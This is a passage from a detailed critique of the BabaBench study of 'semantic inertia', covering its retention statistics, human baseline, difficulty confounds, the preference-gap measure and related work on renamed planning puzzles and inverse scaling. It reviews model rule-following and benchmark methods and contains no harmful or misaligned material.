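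Qwen2.5-72B had the same retention as people when it wrote code, although it solved far fewer levels. The 95% intervals for retention run from about 0.6 to 1.2 for Qwen, about 0.7 to 1.0 for people, and about 0.1 to 0.5 for Claude as a direct policy. Qwen writing code clearly kept more of its performance than Claude did writing moves, but Qwen's interval is too wide to establish that it matched people.

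Code didn't protect every model this well. With code, Claude retained 0.45 and Gemini 0.44, about double their direct figures but around half of Qwen's. Llama-3-70B retained 0.50.

Retention is only useful if a player does reasonably well on Tier 1. DeepSeek's direct retention of 0.75 looks close to the human value, but it comes from solving only 8 levels in Tier 1 and 6 in Tier 2. The interval runs from about 0.3 to 1.9, so DeepSeek may have done much worse on Tier 2 or nearly twice as well. GPT-OSS-120B has a retention of 1.00 with code because it solved three levels in each tier.

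This problem is called a floor effect. A model that already fails almost everything can't score much lower when the task gets harder. Five of the eight models solved under a fifth of Tier 1 as direct policies without the step-by-step line, so we can learn little about priors from their scores. Qwen2.5-7B fell from 4 levels to 1, a 75% drop, but different results on two levels could have erased most of it.

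Xu and colleagues don't report a score for random moves, so it's also hard to say what a model would score without understanding the game. Some levels are very short, and two random moves would solve the sample level one time in sixteen. A few of the six Tier 2 levels that Claude and Gemini solved could be lucky guesses, and so could a large part of the weaker models' Tier 1 scores.

### Two models with unusual results

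GPT-OSS-120B did much worse than its size and date would suggest. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (August 2025) describes training the model for reasoning and tool use. Yet when it wrote code, the model solved only three Tier 1 levels, half as many as the far smaller Qwen2.5-7B.

Formatting is one possible reason. OpenAI (2025) trained the GPT-OSS models on a conversation layout called harmony and warns that they "will not work correctly" without it. Commercial hosts usually apply the layout automatically, but researchers who build their own set-up must apply it themselves. Kundel also warns developers in *Verifying gpt-oss implementations* that getting the models to perform as expected might take some time. Xu and colleagues don't say how they ran GPT-OSS-120B, so this explanation is a guess. Whatever the reason, the model failed 41 of 45 ordinary levels, so its Tier 2 score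 can't show much about how model size affects semantic inertia, although Xu and colleagues use it for that purpose.

Xu and colleagues capped the models' output at 16,000 tokens. As a direct policy, DeepSeek-V3.2 averaged 7,380 tokens of reasoning on Tier 1 and 16,000 on Tiers 2 and 3, so nearly every run on those two tiers reached the limit.

DeepSeek still produced short answers on those levels, averaging about 13 tokens on Tier 2, but it may have had to answer before it finished reasoning. Its Tier 2 score therefore reflects both the contradictory rules and the cap. A higher cap might have raised the score, or DeepSeek might have kept reasoning without reaching an answer. Claude and Gemini averaged only about 3,300 and 2,100 tokens of reasoning on Tier 2, so the cap doesn't explain the drops in their scores.

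### The human baseline

Xu and colleagues say that the players in the human test had a tutorial video. They give no other details about the test, such as how many people played, whether any of them already knew the game, how long they had, or whether they could undo moves and restart.

The scores correspond to exactly 43, 37 and 39 levels. If several people had each played every level, their average would usually include a fraction of a level. The scores look more like those of one player, or of a group in which only one person played each level. If it was one player, the intervals in the table account only for chance in which levels came up, not for differences between people.

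Such gaps are common. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked 101 reports on benchmarks that ask questions about pictures and found that 27.7% gave a human score without the number of participants. It also measured how test conditions affect human scores. People averaged 66.9% when they saw each picture for 80 milliseconds and read the question afterwards, and 81.0% when they read the question first and looked for as long as they liked. Of the 20 models it tested on the same questions, 13 beat the lower human score and 6 beat the higher one.

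In BabaBench the conditions for people and models probably differed even more. Someone playing the game normally sees the board change after every key press and can correct a mistake immediately, but the models got no such feedback. A person who forgets that WALL IS YOU is in force finds out on the first move, when the wall moves and Baba doesn't. The video may also have taught players that objects without rules have no effect, which the models' prompt didn't mention.

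The 69-point gap between people and Claude on Tier 2 therefore isn't a fair measure of how much better people are at following strange rules. Retention partly avoids this problem because it compares people with themselves, and advantages such as a tutorial apply to both tiers. But immediate feedback could help more on Tier 2, where a first guess based on priors is more often wrong. Some of the human retention of 0.86 may come from people noticing and recovering from errors.

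### What the table establishes

Xu and colleagues call the models' results on Tier 2 a "catastrophic failure of inhibition". Scores did drop sharply for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, two strong 2025 models, and for the older o1-preview. But the scores record only whether each attempt won, so they don't show that a failure of inhibition caused the drop.

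## Whether the drop comes from the prior or from harder puzzles

Xu and colleagues attribute the drop from Tier 1 to Tier 2 to semantic inertia. The scores support this only if three things are true:

- Tier 2 levels are no harder than Tier 1 levels, apart from the conflict between rules and priors.
- The models understand the words in the rules.
- The familiar names lead the models towards wrong moves, and don't just stop being useful.

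Xu and colleagues use Tier 1 as a control for difficulty. They write that it ensures failures in the higher tiers don't come from poor search or perception. A model that wins Tier 1 levels can read a map and plan a path, but Tier 2 levels might still need more planning.

### How much harder Tier 2 could be

Two levels with the same map can differ in difficulty. In the paper's sample level, Baba wins by moving RIGHT twice. If WALL IS YOU replaces BABA IS YOU and WALL IS STOP on that map, the player controls all 15 walls in the ring. The flag is in a gap between two of them, so a single UP or DOWN wins. The version with the strange rule has the shorter solution, and a random first move wins half the time. On another map, the same rule change could make the solution much longer.

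Each move under WALL IS YOU also shifts 15 walls, whereas a move in the original level shifts only Baba and perhaps a rock. A model that works out every object's position after each move therefore has far more positions to get right.

Models make many mistakes of this kind even when no prior is involved. *Grid-Bench* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2026) gave six models a grid of numbers, exact rules and a list of events, and asked for the complete final grid. GPT-5.6 Sol got the whole grid right in 95% of cases after one event and in 13% after 64 events. Those figures include three- and four-dimensional grids. On flat grids like those in Baba Is You, it got 62 of 64 right after one event and 49 of 64 after 16 events, while Kimi K2.5 fell from 56 to 13 on the same tests.

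One type of event in *Grid-Bench* moves every object with a given label in a straight line until something blocks it or it reaches a step limit. This is close to pressing an arrow key under WALL IS YOU. With 8 to 64 events, GPT-5.6 Sol got 41 of 96 such grids right and Kimi K2.5 got 10. The test is stricter than a Baba level because all of about 250 cells must be correct, while a player may only need to know where a few objects are. Most of GPT-5.6 Sol's wrong grids after 16 events had at most five wrong cells, and some errors that small wouldn't lose a game.

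Xu and colleagues don't report how long the solutions in either tier are. A difference in length could have a large effect, because the models write all their moves without seeing the board. Suppose, purely for illustration, that Tier 1 levels take 5 moves and Tier 2 levels take 19, that one wrong move loses the level, and that priors play no part. If Claude Sonnet 4.5 gets each move right 90% of the time and people, who can see the board, get each move right 99% of the time, their success rates would be:

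```
            5 moves           19 moves
Claude      0.90^5 = 0.59     0.90^19 = 0.14
People      0.99^5 = 0.95     0.99^19 = 0.83
```

Claude's real scores were 58% and 13%, and people's were 96% and 82%. Longer solutions could therefore produce all four scores, including the large difference in retention between Claude and people, without any semantic inertia.

The length of the models' answers is evidence against this explanation. In the direct tests, answers were supposed to contain only moves. Claude's averaged 14.7 tokens in Tier 1 and 11.3 in Tier 2, while Gemini 3 Pro's averaged 13.5 and 19.1. If the Tier 2 solutions were nearly four times as long, we would expect much longer answers in Tier 2. But most of the Tier 2 answers were wrong, and an answer based on a misreading of the level may be too short, so answer length is only a rough guide to solution length.

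Another result suggests that planning isn't the whole problem. When Xu and colleagues expressed the rules as a structured table, Gemini 3 Pro solved 18 Tier 2 levels instead of 6. Its Tier 1 score rose less, from 28 levels to 34. If both tests used the same levels, as seems likely, Gemini could plan at least 12 of the Tier 2 levels it had failed. The format of the rules made the difference, but this doesn't show that a prior was the obstacle.

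We can't use the human scores to measure how much harder the Tier 2 levels are. People have priors too, as Dubey and colleagues showed with a platform game, so even a real drop in human scores could come from those priors rather than from harder levels.

### What SAFE and PASS mean to a model

The sample prompt describes YOU as the character the model controls and WIN as the target, but it doesn't explain STOP or PUSH. A model has to supply those meanings from training, so it has to use its knowledge of the game's vocabulary while ignoring its priors about the game's objects. Doing both is easier in some levels than in others.

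The commercial game has YOU, STOP, PUSH, WIN and OPEN, which Xu and colleagues use in a Tier 1 example. It also has SAFE, but in that game LAVA IS SAFE protects the lava rather than Baba. Esolang's list of properties doesn't include PASS. The list is incomplete (it also omits WIN), so PASS may exist, but the game has little need for it because objects without rules are already passable. The closest property on the list is PHANTOM, which lets other objects move through the object that has it.

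The two meanings of SAFE sometimes lead to the same move. If LAVA IS SAFE is the only rule about lava, someone who knows the game will walk through the lava because no rule makes it dangerous, and someone who reads the rule as plain English will walk through it too.

The two meanings of SAFE conflict if LAVA IS SAFE and LAVA IS DEFEAT are both in force. In the commercial game, the lava still destroys Baba, but if SAFE means harmless, Baba survives. A model that avoids the lava would be playing the commercial game correctly, but an experimenter who takes SAFE to mean harmless would see semantic inertia. Xu and colleagues don't say whether any level combines these rules.

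A model could also go wrong because it has only partial knowledge of the game. It might have learned that SAFE protects the lava but not that objects are harmless by default. It would then find no rule that contradicts its expectation that lava kills, and it would avoid the lava because it misunderstood the rules rather than because it understood them and failed to act on them.

Writing code avoids part of this difficulty. The finished program printed in the paper has no list for SAFE or PASS, so neither word has any effect, and a model could write the program without knowing what they mean. Some of code's advantage in Tier 2 could come from this rather than from weaker priors.

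WALL IS YOU has no such ambiguity, because YOU means the same thing everywhere. If the models failed WALL IS YOU levels as often as levels with SAFE or PASS, unfamiliar vocabulary couldn't be the main cause of the drop. Xu and colleagues give only one Tier 2 score for each model and method, so we can't compare the two kinds of level.

### Misleading names and missing help

In Tier 1, a model can guess much of a level from the names, because walls block the way and flags are goals. It loses this help when the names no longer match the rules, so its score may fall even if the usual meanings never lead it into a wrong move. Levels with invented names would separate the two effects, but BabaBench has none.

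Researchers who study planning have made this comparison with Blocksworld, a puzzle in which a hand rearranges a few blocks into given stacks. The hand can pick a block up from the table, put it down, stack it on another block or unstack it. Mystery Blocksworld is the same puzzle with the actions and conditions renamed. In one version, "attack" means pick up, "succumb" means put down, "overcome" means stack and "feast" means unstack. The prompt gives each action's conditions and effects, so a solver needs no outside knowledge.

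*On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) distinguishes "deceptive" disguises of the puzzle, which use real words with unrelated meanings, from "randomized" ones, which use meaningless strings. Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024), in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, tried both on o1-preview, which is also in the BabaBench table. The model solved 97.8% of 600 problems with ordinary names, 52.8% with deceptive names and 37.3% with random strings.

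The random strings seem to have hurt more than the deceptive words, which would suggest that losing helpful meanings matters more than having misleading ones. But Valmeekam and colleagues wrote the random version in PDDL, a formal language for planning problems, and the other two in English. They had already found that earlier models did worse with PDDL, so the lower score could come from the strings, the format or both.

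The deceptive words are also a weak test of misleading names. "Attack" has nothing to do with blocks, so it doesn't suggest any particular wrong action, whereas "wall" suggests going around it.

GPT-4 solved about 35% of the problems with ordinary names and almost none with deceptive ones. Even when Valmeekam and colleagues gave it a translation from the deceptive names back to the ordinary ones, it solved only 10%.

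A later study, *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues, 2026), used many more sets of names. It tested QwQ-32B, an open model that reasons at length before answering, on four-block puzzles. The table shows eight of the 21 sets.

| Type of names | Names for pick up, put down, stack, unstack | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | pick up, put down, stack, unstack | 96% |
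| Random strings | tltezi, jchntg, deesdu, xavirm | 65% |
| Unrelated words | whisper, banish, entangle, unmask | 48% |
| Nonsense words | flixate, grample, chonder, sprill | 29% |
| Cooking | chop, serve, season, taste | 27% |
| Opposites | release, grasp, separate, combine | 7% |
| Gardening | plant, harvest, nurture, prune | 5% |
| Opening and closing | open, close, connect, disconnect | 5% |

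The set of opposites is the one most like the rule WALL IS YOU. "Release" picks a block up, "grasp" puts it down, "separate" stacks two blocks and "combine" takes them apart. The words for conditions are reversed too, so "occupied" describes a block with nothing on top of it. Kharlapenko and colleagues describe this set only as "physical manipulation verbs" and don't discuss the reversal.

Replacing the ordinary names with meaningless ones lowered QwQ-32B's score by 67 points, and using opposites lowered it by another 22. If the nonsense words are a fair neutral control, both the loss of helpful names and the conflict from opposite ones contribute to the drop, but the loss of helpful names accounts for about three quarters of it.

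The other rows make this estimate doubtful. "Connect" and "disconnect" are reasonable words for stacking and unstacking, yet that set scored as low as any other. One set of unrelated real words scored 19 points higher than the nonsense words, while another ("harvest", "ignite", "carve", "suspend") scored only 11%. Because sets of the same kind differ so much, one set of nonsense words can't represent all neutral names. Kharlapenko and colleagues conclude that names do the most damage when they fit together into a different familiar activity, such as gardening, but the cooking names scored about the same as the nonsense words.

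The score for random strings has a separate explanation. QwQ-32B often recognised the disguised puzzle as Blocksworld and translated the strings back, using about 2,000 tokens instead of the usual 15,000 to 20,000. Its training data probably included a similar version. Kharlapenko and colleagues also capped the model's output at 24,576 tokens, not far above what it normally needed for a correct solution, so some failures with the other names may have happened because the model reached the limit.

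The one piece of direct evidence that word meanings got in the way comes from adding random noise to the model's internal representations of the action and condition words, early in its processing. Noise would normally be expected to lower accuracy, but here it raised the average. This fits the idea that blurring a misleading meaning helps the model learn the new one.

Newer models' performance drops much less when names are meaningless. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) tested models on 360 planning problems of eight types. Models saw each problem once with ordinary names and once with random strings for every action, condition and object. Both versions used the planning language PDDL, so only the names changed. One of the eight types was Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle much like Baba Is You but with fixed rules.

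| Model | Solved with ordinary names | Solved with random strings | Change | Sokoban problems solved (of 45) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | −41% | 10, then 0 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | −26% | 15, then 7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | −13% | 14, then 11 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | −6% | 15, then 14 |

Gemini 3 Pro is also in the BabaBench table. With meaningless names it kept 87% of its planning score, but as a direct policy it scored only 21% as high on Tier 2 as on Tier 1. If losing meaningful names lowers its score about as much in Baba Is You as in the planning problems, that loss explains only a small part of the drop between tiers. The rest would have to come from misleading names, unclear rule words or harder levels.

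The comparison is rough, because the PDDL files spell out every rule and the Baba prompt doesn't. Recognizing the disguised puzzles could also have helped. Corrêa and colleagues read Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning and found that it consistently identified four of the disguised puzzle types, including Sokoban, but never the other four. On those other four, Gemini 3 Pro solved 128 problems without the disguise and 112 with it, a drop of 12.5%, so its overall result doesn't seem to depend on recognition.

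In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), Gemini 3 Flash solved 97.0% of Mystery Blocksworld problems without help from planning software, while GPT-5.4 solved 33.3%. Mystery Blocksworld's strange names may not explain GPT-5.4's low score, because it scored even lower, 21.3%, on a task about moving crates between depots, which uses ordinary names. The scores are also somewhat uncertain because another model judged whether each answer matched a reference plan, and it may have rejected correct plans that took a different route.

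### A conflict with almost no planning

Albright, Muktadir and colleagues (2026) removed planning difficulty altogether in *Absurd World*. They described a football shootout in which two teams take five shots each and asked models who won, which requires only counting to five. They then changed the rules or the objects and tested each of 14 models on 100 matches per version.

| Version | Cheaper models | More expensive models | Reasoning models |
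|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary scoring | 98.8% | 93.7% | 100% |
| Teams earn ice cream instead of points | 98.8% | 95.0% | 100% |
| Teams earn cars instead of points | 99.0% | 93.4% | 100% |
| The lowest score wins | 99.2% | 91.0% | 100% |
| Missing the net scores a point | 95.6% | 84.6% | 100% |

Hits and misses were equally likely, so counting misses was no harder than counting hits. The ice cream and car versions, which are strange but don't contradict how scoring normally works, made almost no difference to accuracy. When misses were rewarded, which does contradict normal scoring, accuracy fell by 3 points for the cheaper models and 9 for the expensive ones. We would expect this pattern if the prior lowers accuracy and strangeness alone has little effect.

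The evidence that the drop comes from a prior is incomplete. "The lowest score wins" also contradicts ordinary football, yet the cheaper models did slightly better with it than with the usual rule. The average for the expensive models depends heavily on Gemma 2 27B, which fell from 81% to 48% when misses scored. Albright and colleagues also found that the models whose certainty they measured were less certain when they were wrong. They say this doesn't establish a bias towards priors, because the errors could be due to chance.

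The wrong answers could help show whether the drop comes from the prior or from harder puzzles. When misses score points, a model that follows its prior will name the team with more hits, while one that miscounts will sometimes name that team and sometimes call a draw. Albright and colleagues report only how many answers were right.

The two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and Nemotron Ultra, made no mistakes in any version. But when the prompt included three worked examples and the questions came from a harder selection, R1 scored 98% with ordinary scoring and 88% when the rules said that misses scored. A contradictory rule can still cause errors in a reasoning model, even in a task this simple.

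Apart from Gemma's 33-point fall, these effects are much smaller than Claude's 44-point drop on BabaBench, but they could add up over a longer task. A model that reverts to its prior in 3% of decisions will do so at least once in about a quarter of ten-move levels. The size of the BabaBench drop alone therefore isn't evidence against the prior as a cause, though other causes may also contribute.

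### A control level that would separate the explanations

Xu and colleagues partly answer these objections in two ways. Their probability test requires only one move, so a model can't fail it by making a mistake partway through a long plan. However, they ran it on Llama-3, Pythia and Qwen3 models, not on Claude, Gemini or o1-preview, whose scores fell most. They also repeated parts of the test with names swapped, such as BABA for ROCK. Both names are familiar, so the swap doesn't show how a model would do with no prior at all.

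A better control would keep the board and its solution the same and change only the names. In this example, `x` is the object the player controls, `z` blocks the way and `f` is the flag:

```
. . . . .
. x z f .
. . . . .
```

An experimenter could give each model three versions:

- Ordinary names: `x` is Baba and `z` is a wall, with BABA IS YOU and WALL IS STOP.
- Invented names: `x` is a dax and `z` is a fep, with DAX IS YOU and FEP IS STOP.
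- Contradictory names: `x` is a wall and `z` is Baba, with WALL IS YOU and BABA IS STOP.

In all three versions, FLAG IS WIN holds and UP, RIGHT, RIGHT, DOWN wins. They also have the same number of moves, moving objects and rules. In the contradictory version, a model that still acts as if it controls Baba will answer RIGHT, because Baba is next to the flag. That answer fails because the model controls the wall, and Baba blocks it.

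The prompt should define YOU, STOP and WIN, specify that objects without rules do nothing, and omit the game's title. The invented names should change from level to level, because a single set of nonsense words might be unusually easy or hard. With 200 independent levels in each version, the 95% interval for the difference between two versions would extend at most about 10 points either way.

If only one cause were at work, a model that solves 60% of the levels with ordinary names might produce one of these patterns (invented figures):

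| Cause of the BabaBench drop | Ordinary names | Invented names | Contradictory names |
|---|---|---|---|
| The prior misleads the model | 60% | 60% | 15% |
| The model misses the help of familiar names | 60% | 15% | 15% |
| Tier 2 levels are harder or their rule words are unclear | 60% | 60% | 60% |

In a real model, the drop would probably come from both the prior and the harder puzzles. The wrong answers would then help show how much comes from the prior. If the model wrongly answers RIGHT much more often with contradictory names than with invented ones, it is still choosing moves as if it controlled Baba.

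## Whether larger models are more prone to it

Xu and colleagues argue that semantic inertia gets worse as models get larger. They suggest that a larger model learns stronger expectations about walls and lava from its training text, which makes those expectations harder to override with a rule in the prompt. This would be a case of inverse scaling, in which larger models in a family do worse on a task than smaller ones, though on most tasks they do better.

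Their main evidence is the single-move test, which measures how strongly a model prefers the move the rules require.

### The preference gap

The test has 45 scenarios with rules that contradict priors, such as WALL IS YOU and LAVA IS SAFE. For each scenario, Xu and colleagues labelled which of the four moves the rules require and which the prior suggests. Their plain-language prompt described the board, stated the rule ("The rule is: 'Wall is You'") and asked which of UP, DOWN, LEFT and RIGHT was correct. A code-style prompt gave the same rule as an assignment, `'Wall': 'You'`, and asked which move was valid under the transition function. They shuffled the order of the moves so that a model couldn't do well by favouring the first option.

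The models wrote no reasoning. From the probabilities of the moves, Xu and colleagues calculated the preference gap:

```
ΔP = P(move the rules require) − P(move the prior suggests)
```

ΔP ranges from −1 to 1. A positive value means the model gives a higher probability to the move the rules require than to the move the prior suggests, and Xu and colleagues count a negative value as semantic inertia. On the small board from the first section, with the middle row `. b w f .` and the rule WALL IS YOU, the rules require RIGHT and the prior suggests UP, the start of Baba's detour. A model that gives RIGHT a probability of 0.3 and UP a probability of 0.5 has a ΔP of −0.2.

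A value near zero is harder to interpret. These two models (with invented figures) have the same ΔP on that board:

| Model | UP | DOWN | LEFT | RIGHT | ΔP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| B | 0.48 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0 |

Only Model B shows a conflict between the rule and the prior. It gives almost no probability to DOWN and LEFT, and splits the rest evenly between the move that follows the rule and the move that follows the prior. Model A gives every move the same probability, and may not have processed the question correctly.

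Labeling only one move as the prior's can also affect ΔP. UP and DOWN start equally good detours on this board, so a model that gives 0.35 to UP, 0.35 to DOWN and 0.3 to RIGHT puts 70% of its probability on going around the wall. Its ΔP is only −0.05 because the formula counts only one detour. Xu and colleagues don't explain what they did when two moves fit the prior.

### The results for ten models

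Xu and colleagues tested three families of open models. The Pythia models are base models, which have had only pretraining, while the Qwen3 and Llama-3 models were also trained to follow instructions. Each cell gives the average ΔP over the scenarios, with its 95% confidence interval in brackets. M and B stand for millions and billions of parameters.

| Model | Plain language | Code-style |
|---|---|---|
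| Pythia 160M | 0.155 (0.103 to 0.208) | 0.018 (0.013 to 0.024) |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.030 (−0.012 to 0.072) | 0.091 (0.014 to 0.168) |
| Pythia 12B | −0.112 (−0.201 to −0.022) | 0.180 (0.083 to 0.278) |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.484 (0.389 to 0.578) | 0.098 (0.011 to 0.186) |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.172 (0.053 to 0.291) | 0.160 (0.066 to 0.254) |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.089 (−0.026 to 0.203) | 0.252 (0.162 to 0.342) |
| Llama-3 1B | −0.098 (−0.198 to 0.002) | 0.091 (0.010 to 0.172) |
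| Llama-3 3B | −0.096 (−0.164 to −0.028) | 0.145 (0.091 to 0.198) |
| Llama-3 8B | −0.157 (−0.269 to −0.045) | 0.223 (0.140 to 0.307) |
| Llama-3 70B | −0.183 (−0.299 to −0.067) | 0.290 (0.199 to 0.381) |

The January 2026 preprint by Xu and colleagues has the same averages without the intervals. The preprint has the middle family as Qwen2.5 in its text but Qwen3 in its table. The ACL version uses Qwen3 throughout, which fits the model sizes, since Qwen2.5 has no 0.6B or 8B model.

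The intervals also help interpret averages near zero, because they show how much ΔP varied between scenarios. For Pythia 160M with code-style prompts, the standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average) works out to about 0.02. Its ΔP was therefore close to zero in nearly every scenario, as it is for model A. This may be because Pythia gave most of its probability to words that aren't moves. Xu and colleagues don't say whether they rescaled the four probabilities to add up to 1, and without rescaling such a model would always have a ΔP near zero.

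Qwen3 32B with plain language also has a fairly low average, 0.089, but its standard deviation is about 0.38. It must have strongly favored the move that fit the stated rule in some scenarios and the move that fit its prior knowledge in others.

### How firm the downward trend is

With plain-language prompts, the largest model in each family has a lower ΔP than the smallest. Xu and colleagues write that their t-tests, one for each average, confirm most of the scaling trends. But each test only compares one average with zero, so a family that scored −0.15 at every size could pass all of its tests without having any trend.

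Testing the trend means comparing sizes with each other. The standard error s of an average, which measures its uncertainty, is the average divided by its published t value. The 95% interval for the difference d between two models is then approximately:

```
d ± 1.96 · √(s₁² + s₂²)
```

For Llama-3, the standard error is 0.050 for the 1B model and 0.058 for the 70B model, so the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the two models is 0.15 either side of the estimate.

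| Family | Sizes compared | Change in ΔP | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 160M to 12B | −0.267 | −0.37 to −0.17 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 32B | −0.395 | −0.54 to −0.25 |
| Llama-3 | 1B to 70B | −0.085 | −0.23 to 0.06 |

The fall is clear in Pythia and Qwen3, although most of Qwen3's fall comes between 0.6B and 8B, and the further drop to 32B could be chance. Llama-3 may have no trend. In their text, though, Xu and colleagues single out the comparison between Llama-3 70B and 8B, which differ by only 0.026.

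Both models faced the same 45 scenarios, but the formula treats them as if they had faced different ones. Comparing them scenario by scenario could give a narrower interval. For the Llama-3 change to be distinguishable from chance, the two models' gaps would need a correlation of about 0.7 across scenarios. Xu and colleagues don't report results for individual scenarios, so we can't check whether the correlation is that high.

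By Xu and colleagues' criterion, semantic inertia requires a negative ΔP, not just a falling one. Qwen3's average never becomes negative, so the family doesn't show semantic inertia on average at any size. Llama-3's average is negative even at 1B. Only Pythia's average changes from positive, which favors the rule's move, to negative, which favors the prior's, as the models get larger.

Model family matters at least as much as size. At 8B, Qwen3 scores 0.172 and Llama-3 scores −0.157, a gap nearly four times as large as the difference between Llama-3 1B and 70B. Models within a family also differ in more than size. Meta released its 1B and 3B models as Llama 3.2, months after the first 8B and 70B models.

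With code-style prompts, ΔP rises with size in all three families, and Xu and colleagues conclude that code reverses inverse scaling. But the smallest models did worse with code-style prompts than with plain language. ΔP fell from 0.155 to 0.018 in Pythia 160M, and from 0.484, the highest score in the table, to 0.098 in Qwen3 0.6B. The code-style prompt made almost no difference in Qwen3 8B.

### A small model can choose correctly without using the rule

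If a model with 0.6 billion parameters does better under strange rules than one with 70 billion, a simpler explanation is that it knows less about walls, since it would be surprising if the smaller model were better at following such rules.

On the small board, the flag is to the right of both Baba and the wall. A model that heads for the flag without knowing that walls block the way will choose RIGHT, and so will a model that follows WALL IS YOU. The same problem arises with LAVA IS SAFE, because the rules often allow a straight path to the flag and only a player who expects lava to kill would go around. In such scenarios, a model that ignores the rule completely can have a high ΔP.

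To tell the two apart, an experimenter could use the same board with the ordinary rules BABA IS YOU and WALL IS STOP, and see whether the model's preference changes. This table uses invented figures for the probability of RIGHT minus the probability of UP:

| Model | Ordinary rules | WALL IS YOU | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Large | −0.8 | −0.1 | 0.7 |

The large model has the lower ΔP under WALL IS YOU. Because this value is negative, Xu and colleagues would count it as semantic inertia, and the model does still lean towards its prior. But it is also the only one of the two models that responded to the rule. ΔP can therefore fall with size because the prior has become stronger, even if the model has also become better at using rules.

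Xu and colleagues report ΔP only for rules that contradict priors, so we can't separate these two changes using their figures. They also don't report how often each direction was the correct answer. If RIGHT was correct in most scenarios, a small model that favours the word "RIGHT" would score well, and shuffling the order of the moves wouldn't prevent this.

### Levels solved show no such trend

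Qwen2.5 is the only model family that Xu and colleagues tested at two sizes on BabaBench. The 72B model solved more of the full levels in Tier 2 than the 7B model with every method, and the difference was clearest when the models wrote code.

The direct scores are too low to prove that the larger model is better. Even with the step-by-step line, the interval for its lead runs from about −1 to 28 percentage points. But nothing in the scores suggests that the larger model is worse.

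Xu and colleagues nevertheless treat the Tier 2 scores as confirming inverse scaling. They write that GPT-OSS-120B and Llama-3-70B barely improved on their smaller counterparts, but their table includes no smaller GPT-OSS or Llama-3 model. A slight improvement would also not show inverse scaling, which requires the larger model to do worse.

Both sets of results could be correct. Winning a level takes planning as well as following rules, and a larger model may gain more from better planning than it loses to a stronger prior. Only Llama-3 70B appears in both tests, so these results don't show whether larger models in the same family have a lower ΔP but a higher Tier 2 score.

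### Redefined symbols and the inverse scaling contest

Xu and colleagues describe their result as the first quantitative demonstration of inverse scaling in rule-following tasks, but an earlier contest had found something very similar. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes the contest, which offered prizes for tasks on which larger models do worse. The organizers received 99 submissions and gave awards to 11.

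One of the winning tasks, Redefine, has 1,244 questions that give a familiar symbol or word a new meaning. One prompt redefines π as 462 and asks for its first digit. The model chooses between 4, which follows the new definition, and 3, which follows the usual one. Human checkers agreed with the intended answers on every question they sampled. In every model family, the largest model scored lower than the smallest, and in over half of the families the largest did no better than random guessing.

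McKenzie and colleagues attribute this to a strong prior. Larger models seem to rely more on what they learned in pretraining and less on the prompt. In Memo Trap, another winning task, the model must complete a quote that begins "Absence makes the heart grow" so that it ends in "heavy". Larger models were more likely to finish it with "fonder".

Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, then ran the contest's tasks on PaLM, a family of Google models that included a much larger one. On six of the eleven tasks, scores fell as the models grew but recovered in the largest model. Wei and colleagues suggest that such tasks contain an easier "distractor" task, such as recalling the usual meaning of π. On this account, small models can do neither task and score near chance, medium-sized ones can do only the distractor, and the largest ones can ignore it.

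Redefine was one of the four tasks on which performance kept getting worse, at least when the prompt contained only the question. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Prompt | PaLM 1B | PaLM 8B | PaLM 62B | PaLM 540B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 71.5 | 64.7 | 56.7 | 44.1 |
| With one solved example | 69.3 | 65.2 | 64.6 | 65.3 |
| With one solved example and its reasoning | 47.8 | 62.5 | 64.8 | 71.4 |

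A single solved example raised the 540B model's score by 21 points, which removed most of the decline. When the example also showed the reasoning, scores rose with model size, but mainly because the 1B model did much worse. The 540B model gained only 6 points from the added reasoning.

The distractor explanation doesn't account for the smallest model's score of 71.5%, since a model that can do neither task should score near 50%. Copying from the prompt could account for it, because a model that repeats the first digit it sees in "462" answers 4, which is correct. Copying also works on the solved example that Wei and colleagues used, where the task is to treat numbers as text, without doing any calculation, and give the first digit of "998+109". The correct answer is 9, and the tempting wrong answer is 1, the first digit of the sum, 1,107. A model that can't add won't get 1 by calculating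 the sum, so its lack of knowledge helps it answer correctly, as it does for a model that doesn't know walls block.

"Larger" can also refer to training computation, which is how McKenzie and colleagues use it, so a model can be larger because it has more parameters or because it was trained on more text. PaLM 1B was trained on 40 billion tokens and PaLM 8B on 780 billion, so they differ in the amount of training text as well as in parameters. *Emergent inabilities?* (2023) raises the possibility that a single model could get worse at the contest tasks as its training continues.

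Two other studies found inverse scaling when terms were redefined. In one of them, *Pitfalls of Scale*, Stringli, Lymperaiou and colleagues (2025) gave new values to physical constants and units of measurement. Larger models did worse and were more confident in their wrong answers. Changing the prompt or answer format affected the results but didn't stop models from falling back on memorised values.

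*The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail* (2023) found inverse scaling in Python code. Its prompts began by swapping two built-in functions, for example with `len, print = print, len`, so that each name called the other function. The models preferred code that used the names in the ordinary way, which was now wrong. Putting a rule into code therefore doesn't always make larger models better at following it, because models also have strong priors about names like `len` and `print`.

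### Flipped labels, where larger models did better

Tests that teach a contradictory rule through examples have found the opposite. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues (2023) showed models short texts with the wrong labels, such as positive film reviews marked "negative" and vice versa. They gave the models 16 examples of each label, then a new text to classify.

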